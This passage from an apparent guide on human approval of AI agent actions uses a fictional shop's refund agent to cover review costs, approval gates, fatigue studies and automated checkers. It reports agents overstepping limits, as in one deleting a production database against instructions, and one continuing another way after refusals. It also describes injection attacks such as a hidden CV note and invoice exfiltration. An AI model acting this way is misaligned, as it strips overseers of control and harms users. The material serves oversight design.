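| Monitoring | Only if someone steps in | Dana notices 30 refunds in ten minutes and stops the agent |
| Later review | No | Staff check a sample of last week's refunds |
| Agent's question | Only if the agent asks | The agent asks a customer which of two lamps broke |

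Requests for approval are a minority of an agent's questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work. The agent asked the user to choose between approaches in 35% of cases and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%.

### Why the agent must not decide when to ask

An agent that has misunderstood its task may not recognize that it should ask about it. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but it deleted the database anyway. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* notes that an injected instruction can also stop a model from requesting the review that should catch the injection. Microsoft recommends defining in code when review is required and enforcing those rules in the software around the model. The Australian Signals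 Directorate likewise leaves the decision about when to require approval to the system's designers or operators.

It is useful to let an agent request human review when it is unsure, as long as it cannot also waive a review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the application's specification can require review for certain actions, the agent can request it, and the coordinating software can start it when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual.

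*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines similar triggers in one rule. The system escalates to a person if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Even if an agent overestimates its chance of success, the system still escalates actions that are irreversible or over the spending limit. This rule is too broad for the shop because refunds are irreversible, so staff would have to approve all 500 requests a day.

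### Deny, allow, then ask

Huang and Zhou describe an approval gate that evaluates each action in a fixed order. At the shop, it could work like this:

1. Deny what is never allowed, such as refunding more than the customer paid. Nobody can approve these calls.
2. Allow what is harmless enough, such as looking up the ticket author's order or refunding $40 for a lamp.
3. Send everything else to a person, including calls to any tool that nobody has classified yet.

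Products differ in how they handle a call that matches two rules. Suppose the shop allows refunds up to $100 but wants a person to check customers who have already had three refunds this month. A $40 refund to such a customer matches both rules. According to its documentation, Claude Code applies rules in the order deny, ask, allow, so the refund would wait for approval. Docker's agent software uses the order deny, allow, ask, so the refund would go through without approval unless the shop excluded these customers from the allow rule.

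To decide which actions are harmless enough to run without a person's approval, the shop can sort them by how reversible they are, how much harm they could do, and how far that harm could spread beyond the task. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) gives each tool a base risk level and adjusts it for each call. The risk rises by one level if the call affects more than ten records, and by another if it can't be undone. It falls by one level if the call affects exactly one record.

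These adjustments can cancel out. Deleting one database volume is irreversible but affects a single record, so it would keep its base risk, even though one such call destroyed PocketOS's production database. A small number of records shouldn't offset irreversibility.

If people had to approve only irreversible actions, many agents would rarely need approval. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, but nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering. The refund agent sends money and an email on every successful run, so the shop also has to weigh the possible loss against the effort of reviewing each refund.

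### When a review is worth its cost

Four quantities determine whether a review pays for itself:

- p is the probability that a proposed action is bad.
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action.
- L is the loss if a bad action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per action is pL. With review, it falls to p(1 − q)L, but the shop pays c every time. The saving is the difference between the two losses, so review pays when:

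p × q × L > c

Suppose 0.1% of proposed actions are bad, reviewers catch half of the bad ones, and each review costs $2 (four minutes at $30 an hour). Review then saves money only if a bad action would cost more than $2 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5), or $4,000.

Quicker reviews lower the threshold. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds for simulated approval requests, depending on how much information the screen showed. At $30 an hour, these reviews would cost 14 to 32 cents and the threshold would be about $270 to $640. But unlike Dana, the volunteers did not have to interrupt other work to answer.

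Reviews also delay good actions and sometimes block them. Let d be the cost of the delay, f the chance that a reviewer refuses a good action, and w the cost of that refusal. The rule becomes:

p × q × L > c + d + (1 − p) × f × w

In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests. Half of the requests were bad, so staff who rarely see a bad one would probably refuse fewer legitimate ones. If a delay costs the shop $1, reviewers refuse 10% of good actions, and each wrong refusal costs $5, the full cost of a review is about $3.50 and the threshold rises to $7,000.

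The probability of a bad action varies between requests, so a single threshold won't suit them all. The shop might assume that large claims attract more fraud, and that an unusual run of refunds probably means something has gone wrong:

| Proposed action | Chance it is bad | Possible loss | Expected saving from review | Decision at $3.50 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | 0.1% | $40 | $0.02 | Allow |
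| Refund $150 | 2% | $150 | $1.50 | Allow |
| Refund $500 | 2% | $500 | $5 | Ask |
| Allow 50 more refunds after the half-hour limit | 20% | $5,000 | $500 | Ask |

Reviewing all 500 daily requests would take 33 hours of staff time and cost $1,000, before counting delays and wrong refusals. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would prevent about $10 in losses.

Under the rule, the shop could let the agent issue refunds of up to about $350 by itself. The shop may still prefer its $100 cap, because a lower cap also limits the total loss from a series of refunds, which the rule doesn't take into account. With a $350 cap, a fault could cost $17,500 in half an hour instead of $5,000.

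The rule also uses expected losses, so it doesn't account for how much the shop can afford to lose. If a loss could close the business, the shop should require approval even when approval costs more than it saves on average.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the expected harm of an unreviewed action as h(1 + βa), where h is the harm before errors spread, β is the rate at which they spread, and a is the share of actions that nobody reviews. If reviewing an action costs c, the average cost per action is (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa). This is lowest when a is (c − h) ÷ (2βh), if that value lies between 0 and 1. In the book's example, h is a third of c, and the best choice is to review about a fifth of actions.

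For a typical $40 refund, h is only 4 cents. At $2 per review, reviewing any of these refunds would save money only if β exceeded 24.5, meaning that spreading errors made each unreviewed refund about 25 times as harmful. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error and that all actions are alike. The shop can do better by choosing which actions to review.

### Calls, batches, plans and permissions

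A person can approve one call, a group of calls, a plan or a wider permission:

| What the person approves | Example at the shop | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single call | Refund $500 for a damaged table | Harm that comes from several calls together |
| A batch | Refund 30 buyers of a recalled lamp | One wrong entry among many correct ones |
| A plan | Find the affected orders, refund them and email the buyers | Amounts and recipients that the agent hasn't found yet |
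| A wider permission | Issue the next 20 refunds at up to $300 each | Every way the agent could use the permission |

Hossain and colleagues show how approval of a single call can fail. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. The researchers' approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and traces the attachment back to the raw rows.

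Approving actions in a batch takes less time than approving them one by one, but the approval should still depend on each item. European payment rules allow a customer to approve many payments together. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* ties that approval to the total amount and the specified payees. The European Banking Authority's guidance, *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, adds that changing, adding or deleting any payee's account number voids the approval. The shop should also fix the amount for each customer, since an agent could otherwise move money from one approved customer to another without changing the total.

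Asking a person to approve a plan can keep an agent from spending hours on the wrong task, but that approval can't cover details that emerge later. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code changes. Dana could similarly approve the plan for the lamp recall, then the list of refunds once the agent has found the orders.

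A wider permission needs the most care because every call it allows could add to the loss. Twenty refunds of $300 could cost $6,000, so Dana should judge the $6,000 rather than the first $300. Many products offer an "always allow" button, and each click adds to what the agent may do without anyone reviewing the total. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that command in that project. A permission that expires after a set number of uses is safer.

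### From request to action

Suppose the agent proposes the $500 refund for the damaged table. The approval could work as follows:

1. The host pauses the call and saves its exact arguments.
2. Dana sees the order, the amount and the customer's message, all taken from the shop's records rather than the agent's summary.
3. She approves the refund. The approval contains her name, an expiry time and a hash of the operation and its arguments.
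4. The Payments service compares the hash with the call, confirms that the approval is unused and repeats its usual checks.
5. It marks the approval as used and pays the refund.

This hash, like the one in the gateway's signed permits, stops the agent from changing the amount after Dana decides. Under European rules for online payments, any change to the amount or the payee likewise invalidates the customer's approval code.

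Dana's approval is required in addition to the shop's other checks. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, proves that in its own design a protected call runs only if it passes the ordinary permission check and uses up a matching approval. The approval is used up even if the tool then fails. If the shop worked this way and a reply were lost, the host couldn't retry the refund without asking Dana again. Tying the approval to the refund's idempotency key would let a retry use the same approval.

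Approvals need two time limits, one for how long a request waits and one for how long a decision stays valid. In a sample policy from Microsoft, the approval times out after 30 minutes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets an organisation choose whether a timeout ends the workflow or leaves it on hold. The shop could hold a refund request overnight, but a decision should expire within minutes because the customer might receive a refund through another channel in the meantime.

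The approver must have authority over the action. Dana qualifies because she may refund any amount herself. The customer can confirm that they want the money, but that doesn't make their claim valid. The agent must not have access to Dana's account or the channel she uses to approve requests, because an injected instruction could then lead it to approve its own request.

Some actions justify two approvers. Microsoft's sample policy requires two people to approve the deletion of a user's record, and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro outage. Suppose 0.1% of actions are bad, each reviewer independently catches 50% of those, and each review costs $2. The second reviewer then catches a quarter of all bad actions, so a second review is worth paying for only when a bad action would cost more than $8,000. A second reviewer who simply trusts the first catches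 almost no additional bad actions.

The program running an agent must be able to keep the agent's state while it waits for a person's approval. With OpenAI's development kit, a programmer can mark a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the run then pauses and returns the pending calls, and the program can resume it later from the saved state. This also works when the call comes from a second agent that the first one started. OpenAI's *Results and state* notes that a paused run may have no final answer yet, so the program must not treat it as finished.

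While Dana decides, the shop can mark the table "refund pending" and let the agent handle other tickets. The token that lets the agent act for the customer expires after five minutes, so the host will probably need a new one before making the approved call.

Requests can also arrive faster than staff can review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests have waited. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

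### Official advice and current practice

In the May 2026 guidance, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and to require approval where errors would have serious consequences. Their examples include resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person reviews them. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, although agents tend to fail on the same tasks. For high-stakes actions, they suggest that a person approve as well.

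The guidance gives no figures for deciding when an error is serious enough to require a person's approval. Its example of data leaving the network, read literally, would cover every confirmation email the shop sends. The guidance also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out a refund agent.

Businesses often keep people closely involved in an agent's work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted from 28 July to 29 October 2025. It analyses the 86 systems that were in regular use or on trial. Of the 60 with an answer about human intervention, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

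The survey reached people through events at Berkeley, an online course and professional networks, so the sample may not represent businesses in general. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The question covered any kind of human intervention, so the 68% doesn't show how often someone had to approve an action.

Newer figures measure different things. By April 2026, 15 of the 21 production systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* let a person approve actions while the agent was running. Anthropic's February 2026 study, based on data from late 2025 and early 2026, estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of its customers' tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These estimates rely on classifications by Claude, which couldn't see any review that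 happened elsewhere.

Anthropic also found that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Monitoring can work well for code, which a programmer can usually correct before releasing it, but a refund may already have reached the customer by the time Dana interrupts.

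## How well people judge approval requests

The shop's calculation assumed that a reviewer catches half of all bad actions. If the real rate is much lower, human approval adds delay without making the agent's actions safe. To catch a bad action, a reviewer has to meet four conditions:

1. They pay attention to the request.
2. They understand what the action will do.
3. They can see the earlier steps that bear on it.
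4. They are free to refuse.

Studies published in 2026, most of them about coding agents, found that reviewers often fall short on each one.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when a person answers one request after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of requests for single actions. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

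The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They see far fewer plans than single requests, and they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The contrast suggests that people think harder about plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Anthropic therefore tested how often people catch a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

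With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The set-up raises larger doubts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm a project of their own. A developer protecting a real production database might do considerably better. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after catching one. People who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts more often, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in a post that explains why it was making the automated checker the default.

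Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions allowed everything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Developers' own accounts are similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care may be lower.

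However, about three quarters of them (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A rare and serious request may therefore get more attention than the hundredth routine one, although most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have stood out.

A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, and the participants were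 judging finished code rather than a pending action.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success, so the shop can't find out how well Dana reviews refunds by asking her. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Requests that people don't understand

Even an attentive reviewer may not know what an action will do. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues found similarly uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports of damaged files.

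Warnings help most when the reviewer can easily check whether something is wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people office and everyday tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. The researchers later asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual:

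| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% |

The interrupting alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% on a web search task, where participants could easily check the agent's answer, but only from 7.9% to 15% on a travel task, where the agent had inflated one company's prices. People with technical expertise did no better than the rest. Some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

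Telling Dana that the customer has reported three damaged tables this year would therefore give her something to judge, while a banner reading "this refund may be fraudulent" would be little help.

A better display of the agent's work may also make people faster without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned how a web-browsing agent shows its steps. The new design helped 12 test participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old design. People in these studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

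### A permitted step that completes a forbidden workflow

Some requests look harmless because the evidence against them is in earlier steps. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the request to send report.csv breaks the user's restriction only because an earlier step put raw invoice rows into the file. A person who sees only the final request can't detect the violation.

Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, supplies the missing history. Software outside the agent records which files came from which data, much as information-flow control does with labels. The screen shows the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps, and the reviewer decides whether that effect breaks the restriction.

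The researchers compared four screens in a study with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them bad, for 960 decisions in all:

| Screen | What it showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
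| Full log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Consequence summary | The same facts as the log, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Little of it came from people becoming more cautious about all requests, because approvals of bad requests fell by about 31 percentage points while approvals of legitimate ones fell by only six.

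The benefit of the summary over the full log is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as workflow length, the approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may be no difference. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each screen.

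Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests, and the share may be higher in practice. These volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were bad. With the plain prompt, they stopped 45% of bad requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many safe ones.

The same tracking software stopped more harm when it blocked actions itself. In 240 attacked runs with two small models, the agents carried out 110 forbidden actions without the block and 13 with it. The block also reduced completed legitimate tasks from 214 to 206 out of 240. It depends on a complete record of the agent's steps, and it disrupted legitimate work much more when part of the record was missing.

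### Freedom to refuse

A reviewer who has doubts may still approve because refusing takes time. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything". In their survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody review a request if they benefit from its approval, and that reviewers rotate between tasks. If the shop judged Dana by how many tickets she closed, every refusal would count against her, because it leaves an unhappy customer to deal with. The shop should count careful review as part of her work. The evidence about pressure comes from interviews and surveys, so it can't show how many bad approvals pressure causes.

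An agent also has to keep respecting a refusal as it continues working. Another developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued in another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. An agent may rightly respond to a refusal by finding a safer route, but it may also reach the forbidden result by other means. Salerno and colleagues suggest that products let people choose between denying one action and ruling out an entire approach. The shop could record Dana's refusal with the order, so that the agent can't send the same refund request to a different approver.

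### Rules that users write in advance

People who judge requests badly in the middle of a task might do better if they set rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested this idea with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

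One group approved every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
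| Automated review first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left them to decide later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. Every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked anything participants had requested, but 23 of 35 chose "ask".

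After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules and approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between the rules and automated review did not. The study was a simulation with no real money or data at stake, and the four categories were broad. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, although the result was similar without them. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs.

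Even when automated review chooses the right actions for a person to check, the person may still approve bad ones. In the group with automated review, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

### What automated review can and cannot replace

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a separate language model checks actions that might be risky and allows or blocks them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

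For clearly dangerous commands, the checker could replace routine prompts with little loss. In the test with 1,053 people, the checker missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure how often ordinary sessions cause harm.

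An outside company that Anthropic commissioned found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well auto mode's checker works, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it.

Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but notes that the checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download a package before running the tests. The package steals data, but the command looks like ordinary setup. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

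Automated checkers did much worse in an independent test. Yang and colleagues measured how often the checkers in three coding agents approved actions outside the permitted scope. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of these actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Switching to a stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

The two tests gave different results mainly because they covered different kinds of mistake. Anthropic's planted commands were dangerous in themselves. In the other test, the agents took ordinary actions, such as deleting old files, that were wrong only because the files belonged to someone else or to another part of the system. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Once the researchers added those rules to the requests, the checkers missed only 8–26% of forbidden actions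 and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

Stating the rules did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible, but a user can forbid small, reversible actions too.

Anthropic found a related problem with the checker, which missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

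A checker can therefore take over looking for obviously dangerous commands. It can't apply a restriction it hasn't been given, and it may misjudge what a person meant to permit. A human reviewer may know both, which is a reason to keep one for the most serious actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

That advice seems to conflict with the 13.6% catch rate. It makes sense if people do much better when examining a single production change than when clicking through dozens of prompts. The rejected plans and the developers' survey suggest they do, but neither measured how many dangerous changes people catch when examining a single change.

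### What a low catch rate does to the shop's rule

With the shop's figures of 0.1% bad actions and $2 per review, a lower catch rate raises the smallest loss that justifies a review:

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Smallest loss that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|
| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues' consequence summary | $2,600 |
| 50% | The shop's assumption | $4,000 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | $14,700 |
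| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $40,000 |

The $2 covers four minutes of work, but a person who approves by reflex might spend only five seconds, which costs about 4 cents. At a 13.6% catch rate, that lowers the threshold to about $300. The click might then be worth its cost, but the agent could still be unsafe because 86% of bad actions would get through.

The lower rate also changes the shop's decision about reviewing $500 refund requests. The shop estimated that 2% of these requests are bad and that a review costs $3.50, including delays and wrong refusals. If Dana caught 13.6% of the bad requests, each review would save only $1.36 on average. She would need to catch at least 35% to cover the cost. Reviewing a request for another 50 refunds after the half-hour limit is still worthwhile, because with a 20% chance of losing $5,000, the review would save $136 on average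 even at the lower rate.

The shop could measure how often Dana catches bad requests by occasionally sending her one that the Payments service will not carry out, even if she approves it. Such tests would also show whether a new approval screen helps.

On the current evidence, the shop shouldn't ask anyone to approve $40 refunds. The Payments service can enforce the refund limits, and an automated checker can look for suspicious requests. Dana should receive only a few requests a day, such as those for large refunds or increases in the agent's limits. Each request should show the exact action, the rule it might break and the customer's earlier refunds, and she should have time to read it and authority to say no. An engineer should review any request to delete a production database in the same way. Either of them may still approve a bad request, so the agent's spending caps and the database's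 separate backups have to stay in place after approval.

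## When to divide work among agents as among services

So far, one refund agent has handled every request to the fictional shop, from the customer's message to the confirmation email. The shop could instead divide the work among several agents, much as engineers divide a large program among services. Engineers follow four principles when dividing a program: single responsibility, bounded context, data ownership and independent deployment. Each principle depends on an assumption about services that may not be true of agents.

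### Four principles and their assumptions

Single responsibility means each part of a system does one job and so has one reason to change. The idea goes back to David Parnas, who argued in 1972 that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change. If only the Payments service contains code for the shop's payment provider, the shop can switch providers without editing anything else. The principle assumes developers can change one job without disturbing the others, which is hard to do with an agent because all of its jobs share one prompt.

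*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) applies the ideas of Parnas and of Sam Newman, who wrote a standard book on microservices, to the prompts of three coding agents. Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt contained one instruction to always use the to-do list and another to never use it. Gemini CLI assembled its prompt from modules that each worked alone, but there were faults between them, including one that lost data when the agent condensed its history. Three prompts are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that dividing a prompt removes some faults and moves others to the boundaries between modules.

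A bounded context, a term from Eric Evans's *Domain-Driven Design* (2003), is a part of a system in which terms and data have one agreed meaning and one owner. In the Orders service, "refunded" might mean that staff have accepted a return, while in the Payments service it might mean that the money has left the shop's account. Bounded contexts rely on code at the boundary to translate one meaning into the other. An agent that calls both services reads both meanings in one stream of text and has to distinguish them at every step.

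Data ownership means that only one service may change a given piece of data. It assumes that nobody can bypass the owner and that the owner has the facts it needs to apply its rules. Agents make poor owners because the data in their context, such as an order, is a copy that may be out of date by the next call.

Newman considers independent deployment, the freedom to release one service without the others, a defining property of microservices. Independent deployment assumes that the interface contract covers everything callers rely on. Agents that exchange messages in ordinary language may also rely on each other's wording, which no contract specifies.

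### Refunds in three designs

The shop could combine agents and services in three ways:

```text
Central agent
  message -> refund agent -> Orders, Payments, Email

Embedded agents
  message -> coordinator (code) -> Orders   [agent inside]
                                -> Payments [agent inside]
                                -> Email    [agent inside]

Agent network
  message -> support agent <-> orders agent
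                           <-> payments agent <-> email agent
```

The shop currently uses the central agent design. With embedded agents, each service keeps an ordinary API and uses an agent only for its own judgements. The Orders agent works out which item the customer means, the Payments agent compares the claim with the refund policy, and the Email agent writes the reply. In an agent network, the agents send each other requests in prose, and each decides which agent to ask next.

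| Design | Permissions | Context passed on | Points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent | One agent can read orders, issue refunds and send email | None, since one agent has it all | One agent, whose mistake can reach every service |
| Embedded agents | Each agent can use only its own service's data | Typed fields, such as an order number and a reason | Three agents, the coordinator, and any fact that has no field |
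| Agent network | Each agent has its own permissions, plus whatever it can persuade the others to do | Messages in prose, which may leave things out | Four agents, every message between them, and endless loops |

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), Xiong and colleagues explain, one agent asks another to do work instead of calling a tool. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its abilities. A request becomes a task that may run for a long time, with progress updates and human input along the way. The agents don't have to reveal their prompts, plans or tools to each other. Companies can therefore cooperate without exposing their internal systems, but it is harder to find out why, for example, a refund went wrong and who is liable for it.

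### What the shop gains by dividing

Separate agents can have narrower permissions than a single agent that does all the work. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing their roles. The designer lists what each process needs to read and write, groups the processes whose needs largely overlap, and creates one role per group. If a role can reach data that its processes don't need, the designer divides it further. Sterling acknowledges that a single agent could fill every role, but a faulty step by that agent could then do more damage.

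The shop could also test each agent separately. For the embedded Orders agent, it could replay a thousand old messages and count how often the agent picks the right item, without simulating any payments. Each agent would have a clear owner, so the payments team would be responsible for fixing the Payments agent if it misread the refund policy.

Narrow permissions don't always require more agents, because a service can check every call from a central agent. Dividing the work helps most when no single component should have both the information and the tools, as with the reader and the actor.

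### What gets lost between agents

Suppose Maria writes that her lamp arrived broken and she wants a replacement if it can arrive by Friday, or a refund otherwise. The Orders agent returns "refund, A-1042, damaged", and the Payments agent refunds her, although the shop had another lamp ready to send. A central agent would still have her message when deciding. Embedded agents lose any detail that has no field, and networked agents lose any detail their messages leave out.

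Messages in prose can also change the task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. When they delegated work, they often dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as price ceilings and required approvals. Lead agents regularly submitted their results before the others had replied, more often in larger teams. In one software task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the message was only text that no software enforced, and the agent in charge of the release shipped the package anyway.

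No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Checks happened only where the system required them. If the shop's Orders agent wrongly reported that a return window was open, the Payments agent would probably treat the report as fact. Shekkizhar and colleagues used software to label most of the runs and don't estimate how often each failure occurs. Their agents also had separate employers, unlike the shop's, but agents with the same employer make similar mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a forecasting pipeline in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

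Older systems had these problems too. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers over 1,600 labelled runs. The resulting catalogue, MAST, sorts failures into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

### One model behind every agent

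Dividing a system into services helps contain faults, partly because each service runs different code. Agents that run on the same model share most of what determines their behaviour, even if the shop deploys them separately. An outage at the model's provider stops them all. If an update makes the model read the order status "expired" as a closed return window, every agent may make the same mistake, including one that checks the others.

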